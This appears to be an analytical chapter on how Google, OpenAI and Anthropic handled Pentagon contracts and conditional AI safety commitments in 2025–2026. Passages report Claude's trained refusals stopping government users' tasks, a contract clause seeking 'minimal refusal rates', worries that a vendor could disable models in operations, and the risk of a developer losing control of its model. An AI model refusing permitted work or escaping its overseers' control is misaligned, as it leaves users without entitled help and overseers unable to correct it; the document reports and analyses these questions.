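An archived copy of Google's website shows that its four prohibitions were still there on 30 January 2025 (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025, *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*). On 4 February Google replaced them with three principles, which it called bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. In *Responsible AI*, Google promised to "stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and to assess whether the benefits of particular work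 "substantially outweigh potential risks".

This text kept parts of the old pledge. In 2018 Google had already mentioned international law and planned to weigh benefits against risks where a technology might cause overall harm. Google entirely dropped two promises, those on weapons and surveillance, which were also the easiest for an outsider to check. Its post about the change mentioned neither subject.

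Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, signed the post. They cited a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" without naming China. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and work with companies to support national security. They also noted that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that governments and standards bodies had published their own frameworks since 2018. A year later, Google (2026) said the change reflected its latest understanding of AI's opportunities and risks.

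The argument about democracies is a serious one, because if AI becomes decisive in war, a company that refuses to help its own country's army may be helping an authoritarian one. Many people in the industry had also changed their views on weapons since 2018 because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But the argument justifies only an exception like Meta's, for democratic governments, and Google removed its limits for every customer. It also does little to explain why Google gave up its promise on surveillance, which a company that wants AI "guided by core values like freedom" could have kept while still arming democracies.

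### Pressure from rivals and from the staff

When Google dropped the pledge, OpenAI and Meta were already working with the defence industry, and Anthropic had agreed to supply its models through Palantir. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). Biddle obtained more than 400 pages of contract papers through a lawsuit, many of them heavily redacted.

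Even the full $200 million would have been less than 0.1 per cent of the 2024 revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company, so the money from this one contract is a poor explanation for dropping the pledge. Dow's napalm contract was similarly small for Dow. Google probably worried more that its rivals would become the Pentagon's usual suppliers and that it could lose much larger cloud orders later. IG Farben's executives had a similar worry in the 1930s. Hassabis and Manyika wrote about competition between countries, but Google was also competing with OpenAI.

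AI companies may never have been as reluctant to do defence work as the protests at Google suggested. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed business decision-makers at AI firms of various sizes, then interviewed some of them about the reasons for their answers. He also asked whether firms trusted the Defense Department to use AI ethically and whether they were comfortable with lethal uses. He concluded that the industry saw the department as an attractive customer, and that its contract rules and slow procurement were among the biggest obstacles.

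Bowne is a military lawyer who set out to help the department attract more firms, and companies that did not want to work with it were probably less likely to answer his questions. He also asked managers, whereas at Google the objections had come from engineers. He finished in February 2023, before any of the three companies changed its policy, so his results cannot show why they did. They do make it more plausible that executives had few moral objections to military work once their staff could no longer stop it.

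### Google on classified networks

By December 2025 the Pentagon had launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gave all its personnel access to Google's Gemini models. In March 2026 Google added AI agents that the department's three million people could use for unclassified work, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined the platform in August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

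In April 2026 Google agreed to let the military use Gemini for classified work as well. The agreement covers lawful military uses but excludes mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to a Japanese news agency report reproduced in Sina's *谷歌与美国防部达成AI合作* (2026). Google has not published the terms. On 1 May the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, named Google among eight companies that would deploy AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use" (War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*). The announcement does not include the reported exclusions, so it is hard to know how firmly they bind the military.

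Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher, tried to prevent the deal and left over it. He had proposed a body to review government contracts and written directly to Hassabis, who referred him to two policy staff, but nothing had come of the proposal when Google signed. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (July 2026), Turner argued that Google's restrictions were even weaker than OpenAI's. He also objected to Hassabis's remark that "nothing's changed about our principles", since Hassabis himself had announced the removal of the weapons ban.

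Hassabis could answer that the 2025 principles have not changed, and that the reported exclusion of fully autonomous weapons is compatible with the pledge he and DeepMind signed in 2018. But that pledge also ruled out supporting the development of such weapons, so Google would need to show how it prevents Gemini from helping to develop them. It has not done so publicly.

Other employees have said publicly that they resigned over the deal. Google was vulnerable to resignations because its next model was months late and several of its top researchers had left for competitors, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). In October two more departures drew attention to Google's oversight of its military work, and the BBC reported that others had left or were preparing to (EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*). Resignations on a similar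 scale helped end a contract in 2018, but this time they followed a signed agreement, and seven other companies were ready to do the work.

### OpenAI's contract of February 2026

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February 2026, shortly after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over similar limits. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) names three red lines: the military may not use OpenAI's technology to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons, or make high-stakes decisions automatically.

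OpenAI's published contract language is weaker than this. It lets the department use the models "for all lawful purposes", which amounts to an "any lawful use" clause with some additions. The models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The red line has no such condition, and the department writes its own policy. The directive the contract cites requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued that OpenAI's account of its protections was misleading, particularly on surveillance.

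OpenAI replies that the contract refers to today's laws and policies, and that the department therefore could not loosen the limits by changing its rules. But the published extracts give a version date only for the directive on autonomous weapons. The Intercept (2026) complained that the public had to take the company's word for the rest.

OpenAI puts more weight on its technical controls. Its models run only in the cloud, where OpenAI operates its own safety software and can check for prohibited uses. Company engineers with security clearance also work alongside the military. The telegraph companies that handed over their tapes had no comparable controls. OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. Relying on the cloud is a real obstacle, since an enemy can jam a radio link. But Ukrainian crews already steer drones from far away through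 SpaceX's satellites, and a model in a data centre could in principle direct a weapon the same way while the connection lasted.

On 2 March, after several days of criticism, OpenAI and the department added a ban on intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" to their agreement. The ban covers personal data bought from companies, which agencies might otherwise have analysed lawfully. The department also confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use the models. These were substantial improvements, but banning only intentional surveillance leaves open what happens to Americans' messages that the military collects while looking for foreign ones. The NSA came to hold many of Americans' telegrams in this way.

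The military also seems to have wanted a model that rarely refuses requests. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) found a clause asking for "minimal refusal rates" in a revised version of OpenAI's 2025 contract. OpenAI and the Pentagon both say that the document was a draft, that OpenAI rejected the clause, and that the signed version does not contain it. But the lawsuit behind the document release sought only final contracts, none of the released documents was labeled a draft, and a government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version before withdrawing the confirmation a few hours later.

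OpenAI may well be right, because officials do sometimes release the wrong file. If the clause was in the signed contract, it would be hard to reconcile with the company's statement that it was unwilling to remove key safeguards to improve performance on national security work. Even if the clause was only in a draft, it shows that at least some officials wanted fewer restraints in the model itself as well as in the contract.

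### Approval instead of a ban

In July 2026 OpenAI published general principles for this work, developed with help from David Kris, an outside national security expert. The principles also apply to the Pentagon contract, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). OpenAI will not support systems that select and attack targets without "appropriate levels of human authorization". But a person need not approve each action, as long as people have decided what types of target the system may engage, where and for how long. Work on targeting is "not categorically disallowed", and neither are offensive operations.

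OpenAI says the principles are consistent with its February red lines, but they are easier to satisfy. A drone that chooses its own targets within an area and time set by an officer is an autonomous weapon on most definitions. The red line suggested that OpenAI would refuse to let its technology direct such a drone, but under the principles the company could approve that use after closer scrutiny. OpenAI has therefore narrowed its publicly stated limit, even if the wording of the contract has stayed the same.

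OpenAI's usage policy that took effect on 20 November 2026 still prohibits "weapons development, procurement, or use". It also prohibits national security and intelligence work "without our review and approval", so the rule for ordinary customers is now closer to the one OpenAI deleted in 2024. But OpenAI can grant partners exceptions case by case. Both OpenAI and Meta have kept a general rule while exempting the customers most likely to want to do what it prohibits.

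OpenAI argues in its defence that elected governments, not "a small group of private actors", should decide how states use AI. It supports legislation on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would also bind its competitors and so remove the fear that a more willing supplier will take the work. Until Congress passes such a law, OpenAI decides which exceptions to grant, and it has said that its principles may also change as it learns from hard cases.

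## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lost its Pentagon business because it wanted to keep two restrictions on how the military could use them. OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models "for all lawful purposes" a few hours after the government punished Anthropic for refusing similar terms. Anthropic went to court twice, and the two courts reached opposite conclusions within a month of each other.

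### Two restrictions with different reasons

Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or to power fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained both restrictions in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which he published on 26 February.

He objected to mass surveillance on principle, calling it "incompatible with democratic values", though he supported lawful spying on foreigners. He pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. Because buying the records is legal, Anthropic's restriction went further than the law.

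Amodei considered today's AI models too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, and said the guardrails for such weapons did not exist yet. He did not object to the weapons in principle, and thought they might prove critical to national defence. He called the partly autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine vital. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, but it had not accepted.

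The restriction on weapons was therefore a safety limit, which Anthropic could lift without contradicting itself once its models and their oversight improved, whereas allowing mass surveillance would mean giving up a principle. In court, the company also defended the surveillance restriction on practical grounds, arguing that Claude might collect far more information than its users intended and so break privacy laws by accident.

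### What Anthropic had already conceded

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude through Palantir since November 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version that can analyse top secret documents and is meant for national security customers. Anthropic had dropped some of its civilian rules for these customers. The Pentagon gave the company a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Amodei listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's military uses. Like Brunner Mond in 1915, Anthropic objected to particular ways of doing work that it otherwise accepted.

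In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. Officials asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions, but refused to go further.

Even the last two restrictions may have had exceptions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks for the Pentagon, told the court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said officials should call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its red lines. If he remembered this correctly, the restrictions were not strictly red lines, because Anthropic was prepared to consider crossing them.

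### The ultimatum

In an AI strategy issued on 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every contract for AI services, giving officials 180 days to add "any lawful use" language (Department of War, 2026). He also wanted the newest models available to soldiers within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where "imperfect alignment" means that models do not always behave as people intend.

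On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei in Washington. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If the company refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei called the two threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential. The threats were not strictly inconsistent, since a government can need a product and distrust its maker. But an official who really feared sabotage by a company would have little reason to force it to keep supplying him.

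Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the request. He accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and promised to help it switch. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

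The talks continued anyway. According to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Michael emailed Amodei on 4 March that they were "very close". Later that day Anthropic received two letters from Hegseth designating it a supply chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Claude from military systems within 180 days. Hegseth did not carry out his threat to use the DPA, so no court has had to decide whether a DPA order can override a usage policy.

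In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (5 March 2026), Amodei offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost until it had a replacement, because he did not want soldiers to lose important tools during combat. He also apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post written on the day of the blacklisting.

### Rival suppliers and their employees

Hegseth had told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. OpenAI, Google and others soon took the work.

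On 13 March a group of OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the federal appeals court in Washington, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the California case, 37 people working on AI warned that the government's measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. Engineers rarely defend a competitor in court, especially one whose lost contracts their employers stood to win.

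But the employees were asking judges to stop the government from punishing Anthropic, and a ruling in their favor would not have stopped their own employers from replacing it. Google signed its deal the following month. Google's staff had more success in 2018, when they protested a contract their own company held.

Retired military officers, former judges, Catholic theologians and technology trade associations also filed briefs supporting Anthropic. When Anthropic submitted its main brief on 22 April, nobody had filed a supporting brief for the government in that court. The trade associations were partly protecting their own members, who did not know whether the Pentagon would reject products containing code written by Claude.

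### The Pentagon's case

Hegseth mainly argued that Congress and the president should decide what the armed forces may do, because voters can remove them. In his view, letting a supplier add its own rules would give "unelected tech executives" a say in defence policy. Michael told reporters that a company could not sell AI to the Department of War and then stop it from doing the department's work.

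The Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. This makes it harder to believe that the restrictions would have hampered the military much. But it is consistent with the argument about authority, because officials could object to a company having a veto even if they planned nothing the company would forbid.

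The restrictions also left room for disagreement about which uses they covered. An analyst might search purchased location data for one terrorism suspect's contacts and collect records of thousands of innocent people in the process. A missile defence system might have to fire before anyone could approve it. Officers would need to know in advance whether Anthropic considered the first mass surveillance and the second a fully autonomous weapon. If they had to call the company to find out, Michael had good reason to worry, because an officer facing a missile attack would not have time to wait for its lawyers to answer.

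Michael's second argument was that a restricted model could fail during a mission. In a memorandum supporting the designation, he wrote that Anthropic could change Claude's guardrails and had questioned a contractor about a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record said that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Michael thought the episode raised the possibility that the company would disable its software.

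Anthropic answered that it could not do this. Once the Pentagon had installed Claude on its classified systems, the company had no access to the model and could not monitor its use, alter it or switch it off. In March the government's lawyer admitted that he knew of no way for Anthropic to update the model without the Pentagon's consent.

This was a good answer to the charge of sabotage, but it exposed a weakness in the restrictions, because Anthropic could not have found out whether the Pentagon was obeying them. The telegraph companies likewise did not know what the NSA did with their tapes. Anthropic's lawyers argued that a real saboteur would have quietly signed the Pentagon's terms and caused trouble later. Similarly, a Pentagon that meant to ignore its contracts could have quietly accepted the restrictions, but both sides fought over the wording because they expected it to matter.

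### Two laws against sabotage

The Pentagon could have cancelled Anthropic's contract under ordinary purchasing rules and bought from someone else, and Anthropic never disputed this. Hegseth instead designated the company under two laws that Congress had written to keep saboteurs and spies out of government technology. No American company had ever received such a designation.

The older law, section 3252 of title 10 of the United States Code, dates from 2011 and covers sensitive Pentagon systems. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or "otherwise subvert" it. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions gave foreign intelligence services and terrorists as examples of adversaries.

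The newer law is section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Congress had in mind the Russian software company Kaspersky and the Chinese telecom manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. But the definition covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its function.

Before using section 4713, the secretary must receive a risk assessment and a recommendation from two senior officials. He must also tell the company the grounds and give it 30 days to reply. He must then find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. In an urgent case he can act first and complete some of these steps afterwards. A company can challenge the decision only in the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. It filed both on 9 March.

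### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic sued in the federal district court in San Francisco to challenge the section 3252 designation, Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on dealing with contractors. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked all three on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

Lin found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. According to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), she wrote that officials had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no real grounds to expect sabotage. She had strong evidence. In his announcement, Hegseth attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and in his memorandum, Michael listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons it had become a greater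 risk. The government's lawyer conceded that Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings had "absolutely no legal effect at all", and when Lin asked why Hegseth had announced it, the lawyer said he did not know.

She also found that the government had given Anthropic too little notice, and that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not the saboteur section 3252 describes. Government lawyers had argued in July that AI models are so large and opaque that the Pentagon cannot inspect them as it would hardware. That difficulty is real, but it applies to every AI supplier. In March, Lin had noted that officials never explained why Anthropic's products were riskier than other software that needs regular updates.

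Lin's judgment explicitly left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and move to another supplier, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

### The appeals court's ruling

The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government from the start. On 8 April, three judges refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the supply of vital technology "during an active military conflict". At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

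On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas that Rao joined. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a detailed account of the opinion. Katsas read "manipulate" to include any control over how a product works, whatever the motive. He wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". In his view, Hegseth could reasonably prefer a clean break to a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude.

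Katsas also described a "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down and make military operations fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The majority excused the missing notice. The Pentagon had sent its evidence on 19 March, and Hegseth had considered Anthropic's reply before rejecting it on 3 June, so the judges thought an earlier hearing would have changed nothing. They also rejected the free speech claim, finding that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic because it refused a contract term he considered essential, not because it campaigned for AI regulation.

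Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate", which comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", must also refer to subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked.

### Why the courts disagreed

The two laws explain part of the difference. The narrower one covers "an adversary" trying to "subvert" a system, which hardly describes a company that openly enforces its terms, but such a company can be a "person" who limits what a product does under the broader one. Katsas wrote that his court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Lin was also judging Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which had little to do with the safety of military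 systems and looked much more like punishment.

The wording of the laws does not explain the courts' disagreement over free speech, because on that question both were deciding why Hegseth had acted. The timing supports the majority's view, since Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and the condition he set was about the contract. But the dispute was already in the press by then, and Michael's memorandum cites Anthropic's public statements as a reason to distrust the company. Hegseth probably would have dropped Claude over the contract term alone. It is much less clear that he would have called Anthropic a security risk if it had refused quietly.

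### Refusals trained into the model

Anthropic restricted customers' use of Claude by contract, through its usage policy, and also trained Claude to refuse certain requests. Amodei had told the Pentagon that he knew of no case in which the usage policy had obstructed an operation. But *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court noted Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Both could be true, because Claude could refuse a task that the usage policy allowed.

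The majority cited Anthropic's training of Claude in answer to the company's point that it had no kill switch. Katsas reasoned that Anthropic did not need one because it could shape Claude's behaviour in each new version, and the Pentagon could not use models "that remain trapped in amber". Anthropic could not have interfered with an old model, but Hegseth had ordered the military to adopt new ones within 30 days.

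On the majority's reading, the law covers far more than Anthropic, because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. OpenAI also runs its own safety software on the cloud servers the military uses, so it has more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had. The Pentagon has not designated OpenAI, and the majority's reading would let the secretary decide whether to do so. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

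The majority's concern was still reasonable. A soldier cannot know every request a model will refuse, and an unexpected refusal can be as harmful as a broken radio. The Pentagon could deal with much of this by testing models before it installs them, as Anthropic says it already does, though no test covers every situation.

The government is pursuing the same aim through its contracts. On 5 June Trump issued a memorandum ordering national security agencies to make sure no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system they use, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). He also told them to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against this policy. Even if Anthropic wins its remaining case, the Pentagon will be able to exclude suppliers like it.

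### Further review

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The court had not ruled on the request by mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the section 4713 designation stands and keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' military work, despite Anthropic's victory in California.

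### What the refusal cost

Anthropic's clearest loss was the Pentagon's cancellation of an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had also expected several hundred million dollars of revenue from government customers in 2026, and billions within five years. The Treasury stopped using Claude after Trump's order, and a business partner switched to a rival's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Within days, customers had delayed deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and more than a hundred companies had asked Anthropic what the designation meant for them.

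By September Anthropic estimated its lost business in the billions of dollars, but it needed to show serious harm to persuade the courts. Lin's orders also lifted the ban for civilian agencies and unrelated commercial dealings, so some customers may return. Still, the $200 million agreement alone was a much larger sacrifice than the $9 million contract Google gave up in 2018, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

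The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude. Its 180-day period ended at the beginning of September. On 10 September, Constantin reported that 90 per cent of the classified AI work had moved elsewhere (*Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, 2026). Officials expected to move the rest by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). A sudden withdrawal in February would have left the military without a model that its officials had called by far the best, but Anthropic had offered to keep supplying Claude during the transition.

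Anthropic had offered to give up its other restrictions but kept two, even though it was threatened with compulsion, was blacklisted and lost its largest defence customer. That customer then bought from companies whose limits are weaker or less public, so Anthropic's refusal prevented the forbidden uses of Claude but not of other AI.

Anthropic's refusal may still have influenced the contracts that replaced its own. OpenAI's agreement addresses surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Google's reportedly does too. The Pentagon may have accepted this wording because it left the military more discretion, or because, after a public fight with Anthropic, the Pentagon was willing to give other suppliers terms they could show their staff.

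## AI safety promises that depend on what rivals do

On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, Anthropic published a rewritten safety policy that dropped the company's promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's stated reason was the behaviour of other AI developers, not the Pentagon.

### What a safety framework promises

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will then apply. It restricts the developer itself, unlike usage policies, such as those in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which restrict customers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a safety framework, including Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

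Most frameworks set capability thresholds. One threshold might be the ability to help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. If a model reaches it, the developer has to add protections, such as filters that block dangerous answers or better security for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy to run it. Because these protections take time to build, a developer that keeps to its framework may have to hold back a finished model or delay training the next one while its competitors carry on.

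### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, applied whatever other developers did. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, it required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy matched each level of capability with the safeguards needed to keep the risk acceptable.

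Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the version in force in November 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally".

The difference is clearest at the threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. There, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the developer's models to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is mostly a list of work to do, rather than a level of safety to reach. Anthropic plans to complete ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish the findings. It does promise to maintain its existing protections against helping amateurs make chemical or biological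 weapons, whatever its rivals do.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a model that crosses the threshold for automated research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at or near that level can make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

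Neither promise covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the change. In that case the company would only "strongly consider" pausing. Anthropic has therefore narrowed its promise to pause, giving up the part that competition would have tested.

By Anthropic's own account, competition had not yet tested its promise to pause. Its policy describes pausing alone while careless rivals continue as a situation that "has not yet arisen" but looks likely. Changing the promise early and in public was more honest than breaking it later, and Anthropic had always called the policy a living document. But a promise to pause is useful only if it still holds when pausing would hurt the company. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments,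 and some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything.

The two remaining promises soon became more relevant. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors it had met the threshold for automated research. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not think its newest released model had crossed the threshold. The first promise probably does not apply, because Amodei wrote that month that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second would need strong evidence about the safeguards of every competitor near the same level, and competitors have commercial reasons to keep those details secret.

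Competition leads Anthropic to keep some details secret. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw an unredacted report on how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating. According to Zinner, METR could not pass on the company's forecasts for future models because Anthropic had redacted information that might help other developers. Competition therefore makes a safety promise harder for the company to keep and for outsiders to check.

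### OpenAI's clause and Google DeepMind's discretion

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a clear rival clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements, which lets it relax them. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that adjusting would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

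When nobody knows how careful a rival is, OpenAI's text is stricter than Anthropic's. OpenAI's clause keeps its safeguards in place until the company has confirmed that a rival is careless, while Anthropic's promises to delay take effect only once it has good evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. However, OpenAI's clause can weaken a safeguard that already exists.

OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met the conditions. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, its leaders can approve or reject recommendations about deploying new capabilities, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it.

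Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets out "critical capability levels" at which a model may pose a severe risk without more safeguards. The current version, 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026. An analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, found it better overall than the previous version but concluded that it still relied on internal judgement with little outside accountability. This discretion could let managers respond to a careless rival's release by judging a risk differently or by revising the text, which they have done three times since May 2024.

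According to Semafor, the chief executives of Google and Anthropic suggested in early 2026 that no AI company could slow down by itself without regulators' involvement.

### The case for making promises conditional

Anthropic argues that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would lead development and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the others. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This adds to the familiar argument that someone else will supply the product anyway the claim that a firm that keeps competing can make its competitors safer.

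Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that when recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and thinks it works best for the company in the lead.

The argument is plausible, but it gives a developer a reason to stay at the front in almost any circumstances. Amodei accepts that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety practices. He also thinks Anthropic's own standard is far too low, so he does not consider the trade-off a good one.

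A better argument for a rival clause is that it makes a promise more believable. A firm that would abandon an unconditional promise under pressure does better to state in advance what would make it do so and what it would still refuse to do. Anthropic's policy imposes some discipline of this kind. If the company justifies going ahead partly because its rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must describe what it knows about those rivals, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison is a major factor in the decision, the report also needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, and they can refuse it.

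### Three firms and one defector

An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong when every firm has a rival clause. Suppose firms A, B and C are each about to release a powerful model. Each release carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe with full safeguards and a 4 per cent risk with weak ones. Small independent risks roughly add up, so the total risk is about 3 per cent if all three firms use full safeguards.

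Now C releases its model with weak safeguards. If A and B stay careful, the total rises to about 6 per cent (1 + 1 + 4). If both use their rival clauses to match C, it rises to about 12 per cent. C's decision adds 3 percentage points, and A and B's use of their clauses adds another 6.

OpenAI's conditions would prevent this if A followed them honestly, because A's change adds 3 points to the overall risk. The conditions are easier to meet when one firm's risk does not add to another's. Suppose the danger is a criminal who wants help with an attack and will use whichever model is least protected. Once C's model is available, the risk is about 4 per cent whatever A and B do, so A can relax its safeguards without making much difference, provided its model is no more capable than C's. But if the danger is that A might lose control of its own model, C's carelessness does not excuse A, because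 A would be adding a new risk to the one C had already created.

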